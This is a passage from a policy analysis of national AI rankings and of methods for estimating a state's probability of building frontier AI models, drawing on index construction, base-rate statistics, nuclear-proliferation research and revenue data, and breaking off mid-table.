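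The other three come closer to measuring who builds AI. Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) groups 42 indicators into eight pillars, such as research, the economy and infrastructure. Its latest scores are 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India and 17.24 for South Korea, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US* (2025).

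*The Observer*'s index mixes totals with figures relative to a country's population and economy, as Security Informed (2024) notes. The relative figures help small, rich states, and Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* (2025) attributes Singapore's third place partly to them. But a frontier training run needs a large total amount of compute, whatever the country's population. BCG (2026) uses only totals because it holds that competition to supply AI depends largely on scale. Its six inputs are capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute.

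CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts national projects and does not score countries, so it is not a ranking of this kind.

### How publishers build a score

A composite score takes four steps. The publisher chooses indicators, rescales them to a common range, gives each a weight and adds them up. BCG, for example, divides most figures by the highest in its data, so the leading country scores 1. If a country's rescaled scores are *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, …, *s<sub>n</sub>* and the weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, …, *w<sub>n</sub>* sum to 1, the total is

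*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>s<sub>n</sub>*.

The choice of indicators can matter more than the data. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that a Chinese state institute scored the United States at 78.44 and China at 60.49 in July 2026. China's score was 77 per cent of the American one, compared with 47 per cent in Stanford's tool. The Swiss business school IMD, which takes 37 of its 88 criteria from a survey of executives, ranks China seventh, behind the Netherlands and Denmark, according to VietnamPlus's *Top 10 nước dẫn đầu thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh* (2026).

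Rescaling and averaging can also make large gaps look small. Oxford Insights gives the United States 92 points for AI infrastructure and France 76, although the United States has many times as much AI compute as all of Europe. The score includes data and general technical systems, where France is much closer to the United States.

### When one input is missing

A ranking that adds up scores lets strength in one input make up for weakness in another. Suppose state A scores 0.9 on talent, 0.9 on data and 0.02 on compute, while state B scores 0.5 on all three. State A has the higher average, 0.61 to 0.50, although it has almost no compute to train a model on, and it would still rank higher with none.

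The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a score close to zero pulls the result down. State A then gets 0.25 and loses. Stricter rules penalize a low score even more. The harmonic mean divides 3 by the sum of 1/*s* for each score *s*, and the strictest rule takes the lowest score.

| Rule | State A (0.9, 0.9, 0.02) | State B (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Compute score A needs to match B |
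|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.61 | 0.50 | none |
| Geometric mean | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Lowest score | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Using a state's lowest score as its total is probably too strict for AI. BCG cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI compute as China, which would give China a compute score of about 0.13. Yet Chinese developers trail by months, so their skill must make up for part of the shortage. The average is too lenient, since nobody has trained a frontier model with almost no chips. The geometric mean falls between the two and is a reasonable default, although it is very sensitive to errors in the smallest score. If state A's true compute score is 0.04 instead of 0.02, its total rises by about a quarter.

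BCG's compute score can hide a country's lack of data centres because it averages total data-centre capacity with access to advanced chips. Access scores 1 if no formal barriers exist and 0.75 or 0.5 under export controls, so a country with unrestricted access and no data centres would score 0.5 for compute.

The EU has about 12 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, compared with at least 50 in the United States and 31 in China. On compute, the EU would score about 0.62 with free access to chips, and China would score between 0.56 and 0.69, depending on how BCG grades the controls. Their scores would be similar, although China has roughly twice Europe's share of AI compute on most of the measures given earlier. BCG multiplies measures together only in its data score, where it combines the number of mobile-broadband subscriptions with their affordability.

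### How the UAE came second in the world

Even a ranking with a single indicator can go wrong if it counts the wrong things. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, from the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, ranks countries by total AI computing power, using 746 clusters from Epoch AI's list. The United States is first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates is second with 23.1 million, and China is seventh with 400,000, behind Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India.

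TRG's figure for the Emirates cannot represent chips that were running in 2025, because it is larger than the whole world's stock, which Stanford's AI Index put at about 17.1 million H100 equivalents. TRG also reports only 188,000 AI chips in the country, so each would have to equal about 120 H100s to reach that figure. The Nvidia chips planned for Colossus 2 equal about 2.5 H100s each, and at that rate 188,000 chips would supply 2 per cent of TRG's total.

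Planned sites explain most of the difference. TRG credits the Emirates with 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity, and the planned Abu Dhabi campus accounts for 5 gigawatts of that, or 78 per cent. If its chips are as efficient as TRG's average for the country, the campus makes up about 18 million of the 23.1 million H100-equivalents. The remaining 1.4 gigawatts are harder to explain. TRG may have counted the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE site twice, once on its own and once as part of the campus, but this is a guess.

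TRG's figures work out at 3.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, well over twice what Leicht's plan implies for Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. This is another sign that TRG counted planned capacity, since the planned sites presumably assume newer chips that nobody had yet installed.

Epoch AI's own figures differ greatly from TRG's. Epoch's count of operating clusters in May 2025 gave the United States about five times as much computing power as China, while TRG's figures give it 99 times as much. Epoch's customs data suggest that all countries other than the United States and China have about 3 million H100-equivalents combined, but TRG gives the Emirates alone more than seven times that. China probably does so badly in TRG's ranking because its companies publish fewer details of the large sites they plan.

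Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the same Epoch data in a chapter on national control of AI. It leaves out planned systems because plans change and are less certain. It also covers only state-backed clusters, so its figures are not directly comparable with TRG's. It counted three such clusters in all of the Middle East and North Africa by 2025, and 85 in China.

Plans still matter for a state's future odds. An index could include them if it weighted each site by its chance of being finished and counted only the capacity that a domestic developer could use. In the Emirates, that would be much less than the total.

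### How much places change with the method

Stanford has ranked countries on AI for 2023 twice, using different sets of indicators. The 2024 release put the United Kingdom third and India fourth, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025) then revised the indicators in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*. After the revision, the United Kingdom was sixth for 2023 and India seventh, according to Outlook Business.

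Oxford Insights publishes its six pillar scores, so anyone can try other weights. The 2024 edition weighted all pillars equally, but the latest ranks do not match a plain average, which suggests that the weights are no longer equal. The table compares the published ranks with ranks based on a plain average of all six pillars, and on an average of only the two that matter most for building AI, "AI infrastructure" and "development and diffusion".

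| Country | Published rank | Plain average of six pillars | Infrastructure and development only |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| South Korea | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| China | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Denmark | 11 | 5 | 22 |
| Canada | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 25 | 12 |

France stays near the top under any weighting, but Denmark can rank fifth or twenty-second. The other four pillars measure things such as policy, governance and the use of AI in public services. A government can do all of these well with no prospect of training a frontier model.

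### Have rankings predicted anything?

A ranking is evidence about a state's odds of reaching the frontier only if countries that score well tend to produce strong models later. None of the five publishers appears to have tested this. Fattorini and colleagues describe robustness checks, but these measure how much a score depends on the method, not whether it predicts anything.

National AI rankings are difficult to test properly because only American and Chinese developers have come close to the frontier. Even a guess that put those two countries on top would pass. The Oxford Insights index fails even this test because it ranks China eighth. Iida and colleagues think their index probably understates China's strength, partly because outsiders can see little of what its government does. China was twenty-third a year earlier, before they widened the index's central question and rebuilt its indicators.

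The count of notable language models offers a rough test of how well the rankings order the countries behind the leaders. South Korea came third on that count in 2025, well ahead of the United Kingdom. The 2024 release of Stanford's ranking had placed it seventh, behind the United Kingdom, India, the Emirates and France. The 2025 release placed it fourth, still behind India. This comparison proves little because it covers only one year and a handful of models.

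The test is also partly circular. Stanford counts notable models as an indicator, and BCG includes both notable models and Epoch's Capabilities Index, so releasing a good model raises a country's score. That is reasonable for describing the present, but anyone who wants to predict which countries will build strong models has to remove those indicators first.

### What a useful index would contain

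Instead of giving a single score, Mulani (2026), in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, compares 12 countries and blocs on how much control they have over energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals, and how well they could withstand a shock. Singapore and Israel come third and seventh in *The Observer*'s index, as Taiwan News reports, but Mulani classes both as largely dependent on others, and South Korea, Japan and the Emirates as partially sovereign. These are still judgements about independence, and a dependent state could reach the frontier as long as its suppliers kept selling.

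An index of a country's odds of reaching the frontier would start with the compute that a single domestic developer could use within the next two or three years. It would compare that compute and the developer's budget with those of the leading companies, not with other countries' averages. It would also need a measure of experience, such as the largest model a team in the country has trained from scratch, and an estimate of how quickly the country can connect a new data centre to the grid.

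A ranking should treat access to chips as the probability that supply continues, and multiply the rest of the score by it, as was done for Leicht's coalition. Under BCG's method, a low score on one of the six inputs only lowers the average. The other inputs could be combined in a geometric mean, with results under stricter and more lenient rules shown alongside so that readers can see which countries' ranks depend on the choice of rule.

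The score would exclude the gap, in months, between a country's best model and the frontier, because that gap is the outcome it should predict. The publisher could then check old scores against later gaps. Stanford's yearly data go back to 2017, so a first attempt could use existing data. Someone could drop the indicators that count models, recompute the scores for 2019 and check whether they help predict which countries outside the two leaders had the strongest models in 2025.

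## How can the odds be put into a number?

Even a well-built index would only rank countries, but negotiators need a probability to price a state's restraint. They can estimate one by counting past attempts, multiplying the chances of each step, fitting a statistical model or asking forecasters.

### Counting attempts

None of the 67 countries in the CNAS index has reached the frontier. That doesn't make the chance zero, any more than 67 dry days make rain impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to estimate a chance from such a record. His rule of succession starts by treating every success chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then updates on what happened. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance for the next attempt is

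(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no successes in 67 attempts, that is 1/69, or 1.4 per cent.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to find an upper limit. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 67 attempts, this gives an upper limit of about 4.5 per cent. If the true chance were higher than that, the chance that at least one country succeeded would have been more than 95 per cent.

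Both rules assume that the 67 countries made comparable attempts, but most of their projects never aimed at the frontier. CNAS notes that most countries recognise that building a competitive model from scratch is unrealistic. Many projects are also too new to have succeeded, since governments launched 92 of the 184 in the twelve months to mid-2026.

The estimate changes completely with the definition of an attempt. (The last column uses the exact formula, because the rule of three works poorly for small numbers.)

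| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Successes | Laplace's estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sovereign AI project | 67 | 0 | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Working programmes for compute, models and data (the four places CNAS names) | 4 | 0 | 17% | 53% |
| Spending as much as a leading developer | 0 | 0 | 50% | none |

The 50 per cent in the last row is only Laplace's starting assumption, since there is no data to update it with. The count also excludes the United States and China, and China is the one latecomer that has come close. Counting therefore gives a believable number for the average country in the index if it carries on as it is, but is little help in estimating the odds for a country that makes a serious attempt.

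### Multiplying the steps

A second approach breaks the attempt into steps and estimates each one. A state has to obtain chips, hire people who know how to use them, turn both into a frontier model, and then hold its position. The chance of doing all four is

*p* = P(chips) × P(talent, given chips) × P(execution, given chips and talent) × P(position, given the rest).

Leicht describes hurdles of this kind for his coalition but assigns no probabilities to them. A sceptic might give the coalition 0.4 each for chips, talent and execution, and 0.5 for holding its position. The product is 3.2 per cent. A more hopeful observer who gives each step 0.6 gets 13 per cent.

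The last step, staying at the frontier, is easy to forget. Leicht thinks building a frontier system "helps for about three months". After that, the project has to keep pace with companies that reinvest the revenue from an enormous market, and he expects its governments to subsidise it and perhaps steer their own industries towards its models. A government that only wanted to reach the frontier once could drop the last step, which would double the sceptic's estimate to 6.4 per cent.

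The same chain gives a rough estimate of the near-miss chance, *q*. On the sceptic's numbers, the coalition gets both chips and talent 16 per cent of the time, but holds a place at the frontier only 3.2 per cent of the time. In the remaining 12.8 per cent of cases, it has both and still falls short. Many of those attempts would end just behind the frontier. Leicht expects a first rudimentary model, a few months behind the leaders, soon after the first data centres open.

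People make two common errors with this method. The first is to multiply too many low guesses. People seldom feel sure enough about an uncertain project to give a step 0.95, so the product shrinks as the list of steps grows, whatever the evidence. Ten steps at 0.8 each come to 11 per cent, even though 0.8 is not a pessimistic guess. Small differences also build up, so the sceptic and the hopeful observer differ by 0.1 or 0.2 on each step but by a factor of four on the result. The second error is that people tend to judge each step from where they stand today, instead of assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of good execution, for example, should be the chance for a project that already has 3 million chips and several hundred people from leading laboratories, which is much better than any project that exists now.

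The other error is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the governments are fully committed. If they are, chips, talent and execution each have a chance of 0.7. If they are not, each has a chance of 0.1. The average for each step is still 0.4, as in the sceptic's estimate, but the steps now tend to succeed or fail together:

(0.5 × 0.7<sup>3</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>3</sup>) × 0.5 = 8.6 per cent.

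That is nearly three times the 3.2 per cent the sceptic found by multiplying the averages. The link is plausible, because Leicht expects leading researchers to join only if governments make a real commitment to them. But success at one step can also make another less likely. Leicht thinks American intelligence agencies might lobby to stop chip exports once the project began to succeed, so the coalition could lose its chips by executing well.

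One way to handle such links is a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions in which the probability of each depends on those connected to it. The example with committed and uncommitted governments is a very small Bayesian network. PNNL, an American government laboratory, built a larger one for nuclear proliferation. Its researchers took the structure from theories of why states seek the bomb, asked the laboratory's specialists for the probabilities, and checked the model against historical data. A version for AI could copy the structure and the expert judgements, but there would be almost no historical data to check them against.

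### Statistical models

Political scientists have used the history of nuclear weapons to estimate which kinds of country seek or acquire them. Most use some form of regression, which measures how strongly several characteristics go together with an outcome. A common form is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub>*,

where the *x*s describe a country, for example its industry or its military rivalries, and a computer finds the *b*s that fit the record best. Anyone can then put in the figures for a new country and read off a probability.

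In one of the best-known models, Jo and Gartzke (2007) measured a country's ability to make a nuclear bomb using seven indicators: uranium deposits, electricity, nitric acid production, and four kinds of specialist, from metallurgists to experts in explosives. Herzog (2020), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"*, objects that these indicators measure a country's skills and equipment but capture little about its nuclear industry.

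Herzog's alternative is an index from 0 to 10 of how much of the nuclear fuel cycle a country has mastered, from mining uranium to reprocessing spent fuel. Uranium enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to bomb material, earn up to two points each, and six other elements earn up to one each. He scored 14 countries in years that mattered for their programmes.

| Country and year | Score | What happened |
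|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2007 | 0.8 | Israel bombed its reactor |
| Libya, 2003 | 2.4 | Gave up its programme |
| Iraq, 1991 | 3.4 | Lost its programme after the Gulf War |
| South Africa, 1982 | 4.4 | Had working bombs |
| North Korea, 2006 | 5.5 | First test |
| Israel, 1979 | 5.7 | Suspected test |
| India, 1974 | 6.5 | First test |
| Pakistan, 1990 | 6.5 | The US stopped certifying that it had no bomb |
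| Brazil, 1998 | 6.6 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Argentina, 1995 | 7.2 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

All five successful states score higher than the three that failed. If the scores had nothing to do with success, that would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. Herzog concludes that states below a certain threshold probably cannot build a bomb, and that states which master the whole nuclear fuel cycle without building one are unlikely to do so later.

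But Herzog scored the successful states when they had the bomb and the failed ones when their programmes ended. Syria scored 0.8 partly because Israel destroyed its reactor during construction, so the low score is in part a result of the failure. Herzog calls his index a heuristic tool and warns that future cases may fall outside its thresholds.

Models of this kind have a poor record at prediction. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell, 2016) tested 31 variables that earlier studies had considered important, partly by cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the data and checks its predictions on the rest. Few of the variables explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions. Only ten countries have ever built deliverable nuclear weapons, about a third of the number of variables tested, and with so few cases some variables will fit by luck.

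Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, say that earlier studies mostly explained the past. They built a model to predict cases it had not seen, and looked for "triggers" that lead a state with the necessary technology to launch a weapons programme. But a model that predicts well in one period may fail in another. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow fitted models to one period at a time, tested them on other periods, and found that the causes of proliferation had changed. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, add that the start and end dates of programmes are ambiguous, and that few studies check whether other dates would change the result. They argue that governments should not rush to base policy on such findings.

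AI offers far fewer cases. Only the United States and China have developers at or near the frontier, and they also have the two largest economies and the most compute. A regression on either economic size or compute would separate them perfectly from every other country. A steeper curve would always fit slightly better, so the best-fitting *b* would be infinitely large. The data cannot show whether money, chips or something else put the two countries ahead, or how much of it a third country would need.

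Researchers could learn more from the data by studying developers instead of countries and using the number of months each one trails the frontier as the outcome. There are dozens of developers, and a lag in months is more informative than a yes or no. A prediction for a coalition spending $125 billion a year would still go far beyond the data, because no developer outside the two leading countries has ever had such a budget.

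### Asking forecasters

A forecaster can use information that no formal model includes, such as a change of government or a rumour about a new method. Several websites let thousands of people estimate the same probability and later score them against what happened. But neither these websites nor any expert survey seems to have published a forecast in 2025 or 2026 on whether a developer outside the United States and China will lead or match the frontier.

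Forecasters should be asked for *p*, the chance that a serious attempt succeeds, not the chance that somebody both tries and succeeds. If they gave a developer outside the two countries a 1 per cent chance of matching the frontier by 2030, and thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a serious attempt, *p* would be about 10 per cent. A negotiator who took the 1 per cent for *p* would offer far too little. The question should be conditional: if a government or group of governments outside the two countries spends at least $100 billion on frontier AI, will it succeed? But if nobody spends the money, the site can never score the answers.

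Small probabilities are also very hard to check. Forecasting sites often use the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *f* is the forecast, *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the true chance is 1 per cent, a forecaster who says 3 per cent scores on average only 0.0004 worse per question than one who says 1 per cent. Individual scores vary by chance so much more than this that it would take about 400 such questions to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence. For a state whose option is near the break-even point, the difference between 1 and 3 per cent decides whether its restraint is worth anything.

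Experts overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog about nuclear policy, reviews two volumes of essays on forecasting proliferation and concludes that the spread had been "far below projections". This may be partly because forecasters focused on what states could do and underestimated how many would choose not to. Herzog cites a count in which 24 of 58 economically capable states engaged in nuclear weapons activities before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and only 13 of 83 did so afterwards. AI forecasters could likewise overestimate how many states will try to reach the frontier, but that would not bias a forecast of *p*, which assumes the attempt.

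### Surprises and the floor under small odds

Based on a poor country's budget, the contest formula can put its chance of success as low as 0.0025 per cent. Such a low estimate is not credible, because the formula may be wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong, and the country would then have a 1 per cent chance of success, this adds 0.01 percentage points, four times the original estimate.

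More generally, let *u* be the chance of a surprise that removes one of the usual barriers, *p*<sub>0</sub> the state's chance without the surprise and *p*<sub>1</sub> its chance with it. Then

*p* = (1 − *u*)*p*<sub>0</sub> + *u p*<sub>1</sub>.

However small *p*<sub>0</sub> is, *p* cannot fall below *u p*<sub>1</sub>. Three surprises might raise a weak state's chance.

A new training method that needed less compute could help a latecomer, as the two-engine wide-body jet helped Airbus. Leicht associates this hope with laboratories such as Ami and LawZero but calls it a long shot. He thinks a developer with plenty of compute and talent would probably find the new method first. Even if a small laboratory found it first, its government would benefit only if the laboratory stayed in the country and could scale up the method before larger companies copied it.

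A state that stole the weights of a leading model would have frontier AI at once, provided it had enough chips to run the model. But better models would appear within months, so theft raises *q* much more than *p*, unless the state can steal again or use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

**AI agents in place of researchers.** Leicht expects most of the workers at a frontier developer in 2027 to be AI agents. If a newcomer could rent or download good ones, it would need fewer of the scarce people who know how to train large models. But agents need chips, so a state that relied on them would need more compute, which most states lack even more than talent. The leaders would also have the best agents first, which Leicht expects to widen the gap.

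Agents could therefore lower a latecomer's odds as easily as raise them, and so could any surprise that helps the leaders more. These risks belong in *p*<sub>0</sub> and can push it towards zero. But *p* cannot go below zero, so for a state with tiny odds, favourable surprises matter more than unfavourable ones.

### Three cases

The chain of conditions is the most useful starting point because no other method can distinguish between kinds of state without a record of earlier successes. The table applies it to a poor state, a rich middle power on its own and a coalition like Leicht's, with a low and a high guess for each step, then adds surprises, with *u* between 2 and 20 per cent. All the inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

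| | Poor state | Rich middle power alone | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.02–0.1 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Talent | 0.05–0.1 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Execution | 0.1–0.3 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Position | 0.1–0.3 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Chance without a surprise, *p*<sub>0</sub> | 0.001–0.09% | 0.5–4% | 3–13% |
| Chance with a surprise, *p*<sub>1</sub> | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| **Success chance, *p*** | **0.01–0.2%** | **0.6–4%** | **4–15%** |

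For the poor state, a "serious attempt" means the most it could afford. Nearly all of the lower estimate comes from the chance of surprises. The rich middle power scores lower than the coalition at every step, mainly because it has less money and would face American pressure alone. The coalition's range assumes the coalition forms, which is unlikely.

The contest formula gives similar results. With *r* at 2, it gives a middle power that spends between a tenth and half of a leader's budget a 0.25 to 5.9 per cent chance, and the coalition a 5 per cent chance after allowing for the risks of losing its chips or its members. The record of the 67 countries is consistent with these odds. If all of them had tried, with a 2 per cent chance each for ten and a 0.1 per cent chance each for the other 57, there would still be a 77 per cent chance that none had succeeded.

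These wide ranges matter more for some states than for others. In the earlier example, an attempt breaks even at a 2 per cent chance of success. The poor state's chance is at most a tenth of that, so a better estimate would not make an attempt worthwhile. The coalition's entire range is above 2 per cent. The rich middle power could be on either side, so better evidence about countries like South Korea, Canada or Germany would help most in setting the price of restraint.

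Even the poor state's option to try has a small value, because the state can wait and try only if a surprise makes training much cheaper. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a surprise that cuts the cost of an attempt from 100 units to 5. With a 0.5 per cent chance of a prize worth 2,000 units, trying would then gain 10 − 5 = 5 units on average, so the freedom to wait is worth about half a unit today. The poor state would give up that value by making a permanent promise, but would keep it if the promise lapsed when training became radically cheaper.

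## How much is a place just behind the frontier worth?

Most states that try to reach the frontier will fall short, so the value of trying depends heavily on *N*, the value of a near-frontier system. The running example uses an invented value of 150 units above the fallback, but people who advise middle powers disagree about whether the real figure is large or close to zero.

### The case for second place

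The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical argument for second place in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a technology with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity or the computer, changes the balance of power only as ordinary firms learn to use it. Countries that train many ordinary engineers therefore gain the most, even if the breakthroughs happened elsewhere. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because its manufacturers adopted new machine tools more widely than anyone else's.

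The Foundation for American Innovation gives middle powers similar advice in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026). The think tank argues that they were never going to win the race to build AI, but could lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. Späth, of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes two contests. The United States and China compete for first place, where having the best model matters. Every other state can get "strategically sufficient" AI without building a frontier model, and he thinks most of them waste effort on the first contest, which they cannot win.

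War is a hard test of this view, because armies compete directly. Ukraine has no frontier developer, but more than 200 companies there make AI-powered drones, and some of these drones can lock onto a moving target after losing contact with the pilot. Späth also cites a 2024 study of Maven, the American military's targeting system, in which a cell of 20 people, using AI that is now at least two years old, worked as fast as the 2,000-person cell of the 2003 Iraq war. But Maven was running on Anthropic's Claude by February 2026, when it helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours. An army that wanted the same system would need Anthropic's consent or a good enough substitute.

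Both recommendations depend on a supply of good foreign models. The Foundation for American Innovation wants middle powers to adapt imported frontier AI, and the first question it wants them to answer is how to guarantee access to it.

### Leicht's dilemma

Leicht thinks a state gains little from a "fast-follower", a developer that stays consistently a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if the US government locks down the best models, and those models decide economic and military contests, a trailing model protects nobody. The follower would also struggle to stay only a few months behind, because it could not learn what the best models can do. If access stays open, a state can import the best models instead of building its own and spend the savings on adoption.

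He sees the same problem in companies. xAI fell behind the leaders and now rents its Colossus cluster to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

The dilemma is a strong argument because the follower is a bad investment whether or not a lockdown happens. But it leaves out the cases between full access and a lockdown. *Against Comparative Advantage* treats access as a spectrum, since companies already give different users different response speeds and usage limits. The US Treasury Secretary reportedly used a trip to Japan to tell its government that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. A state might lose the best model and keep the next one, or lose everything for a month. When an American directive took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market in June 2026, users could go back to older ones.

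Leicht grants that the follower has some benefits. It weakens American developers' bargaining position a little, and it lets a government or company train a model on private data without showing that data to a foreign supplier. He would encourage followers through ordinary economic policy, but not with a large public project. So he values *N* more than *A*, but not by enough to repay a big investment.

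### A trailing model at work

Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is a useful test because it is so far behind. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds on Apertus, estimates that it trailed the best American models by around two years at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*), which puts it at the outer edge of what counts as near-frontier.

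Artificialy built the canton of Ticino's translation tool on the smaller version of Apertus, which has 8 billion parameters. On the company's own benchmark, the small model first scored 90 per cent, compared with 92 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 91.4 for Meta's Llama Scout, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026). Further training on translations raised the small model's score to 94. There is no score for a Llama model with the same extra training, so Apertus's lead may come from that training.

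The canton could have kept its documents confidential with a foreign model too. Artificialy's previous tool used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and any open-weight model can run in the canton's own data centre. Apertus added full openness, including its training data, and an assurance about how its makers obtained that data. These mattered to the canton, but they are a modest improvement over a foreign open-weight model.

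Apertus does worse on harder work. It trails similar-sized open models in programming and mathematics. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it in a chatbot answering questions about the city, told Ibrahim that it had not yet used the model for clients because the answers did not follow the sources closely enough, even after version 1.5 was released in July 2026. But the chatbot gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because its search software had picked an outdated source. A better model would not have corrected the search error, which supports Ding's view that much of the value depends on the skills and systems around the technology.

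### Where small gaps grow

A lag of a few months matters much more in hacking. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in only one of ten attempts. The full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

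By that measure Kimi K3 got 60 per cent as far as the leaders, but it achieved about 15 per cent of the result. An attacker who stops at step 17 has not taken the network, and the strongest American models finished the attack six or seven times in ten.

The difference arises because failures compound over the 32 steps of an attack. If a model completes each step with probability *h*, it completes all 32 with probability *h*<sup>32</sup>. A success rate of 10 per cent implies that the model fails about 7 per cent of steps, and a rate of 65 per cent implies that it fails about 1.3 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty, and this calculation gives averages of about 12 and 26 completed steps, somewhat below the measured ones. Still, the same effect should appear in any long task that an AI does without help, such as a large programming job. It should matter less in translation, where an error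 usually spoils only one sentence.

Ten attempts are too few to determine the size of the gap. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 30 per cent, it would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 per cent of the time. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

A state without special access may face a smaller gap than the tests suggest, because the institutes ran the American models without the safeguards that ordinary customers get, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For defence, having the best model may matter less than taking basic precautions, at least for now. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which an organisation can fix without a frontier model.

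### What customers pay for

Companies at the frontier earn far more than those behind it. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (张, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at about $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. ByteDance, the largest of the six, earns about $4 billion, and MiniMax, the smallest, about $0.8 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba leave out part of their AI business, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

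The trailing models have a much larger share of use than of revenue. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models, Chinese models process 46.4 per cent of all tokens and American ones 35.7 per cent, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). Anthropic handles only 14.8 per cent of the tokens but takes more than half of the spending. Customers therefore pay at least five times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for the others on the site. This is a rough measure of what a better model is worth to those who need one.

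OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so it probably overstates Chinese models' share of the world's AI use. But large companies use them too. Fortune (2026) reports that Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi.

Trailing companies earn little partly because they give their models away. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by mid-September 26 were, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent, while total use of the model grew. 张 also reports that DeepSeek receives about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models. Low Chinese prices also explain some of the gap. A subscription to Z.ai's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($11),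 while ChatGPT Plus costs $20.

For a state, the revenue figures mostly show who gets the money. The users of a cheap open model keep most of its value wherever they live, so a national developer would add only its own profit, which is likely to be small, and control over the model. This suggests that *N* − *A* is low. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) similarly concludes that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model.

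### A model kept in reserve

*Against Comparative Advantage* takes a position between Leicht's and Ding's. A middle power would keep importing American models and prioritize access to them. A state-backed laboratory would also train open models somewhat behind the frontier, as an "always-on fallback" for times when access is severely limited. CNAS reports that more countries are already training models from scratch because they fear being cut off.

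The value of such a reserve depends on how likely a cut-off is. Let *k* be the chance of one, *v*<sub>1</sub> the advantage of having a domestic model during a cut-off, and *v*<sub>0</sub> its advantage when access is normal. Then

*N* − *A* = *k v*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *k*)*v*<sub>0</sub>.

| State's situation | *k* | *v*<sub>1</sub> | *v*<sub>0</sub> | *N* − *A* |
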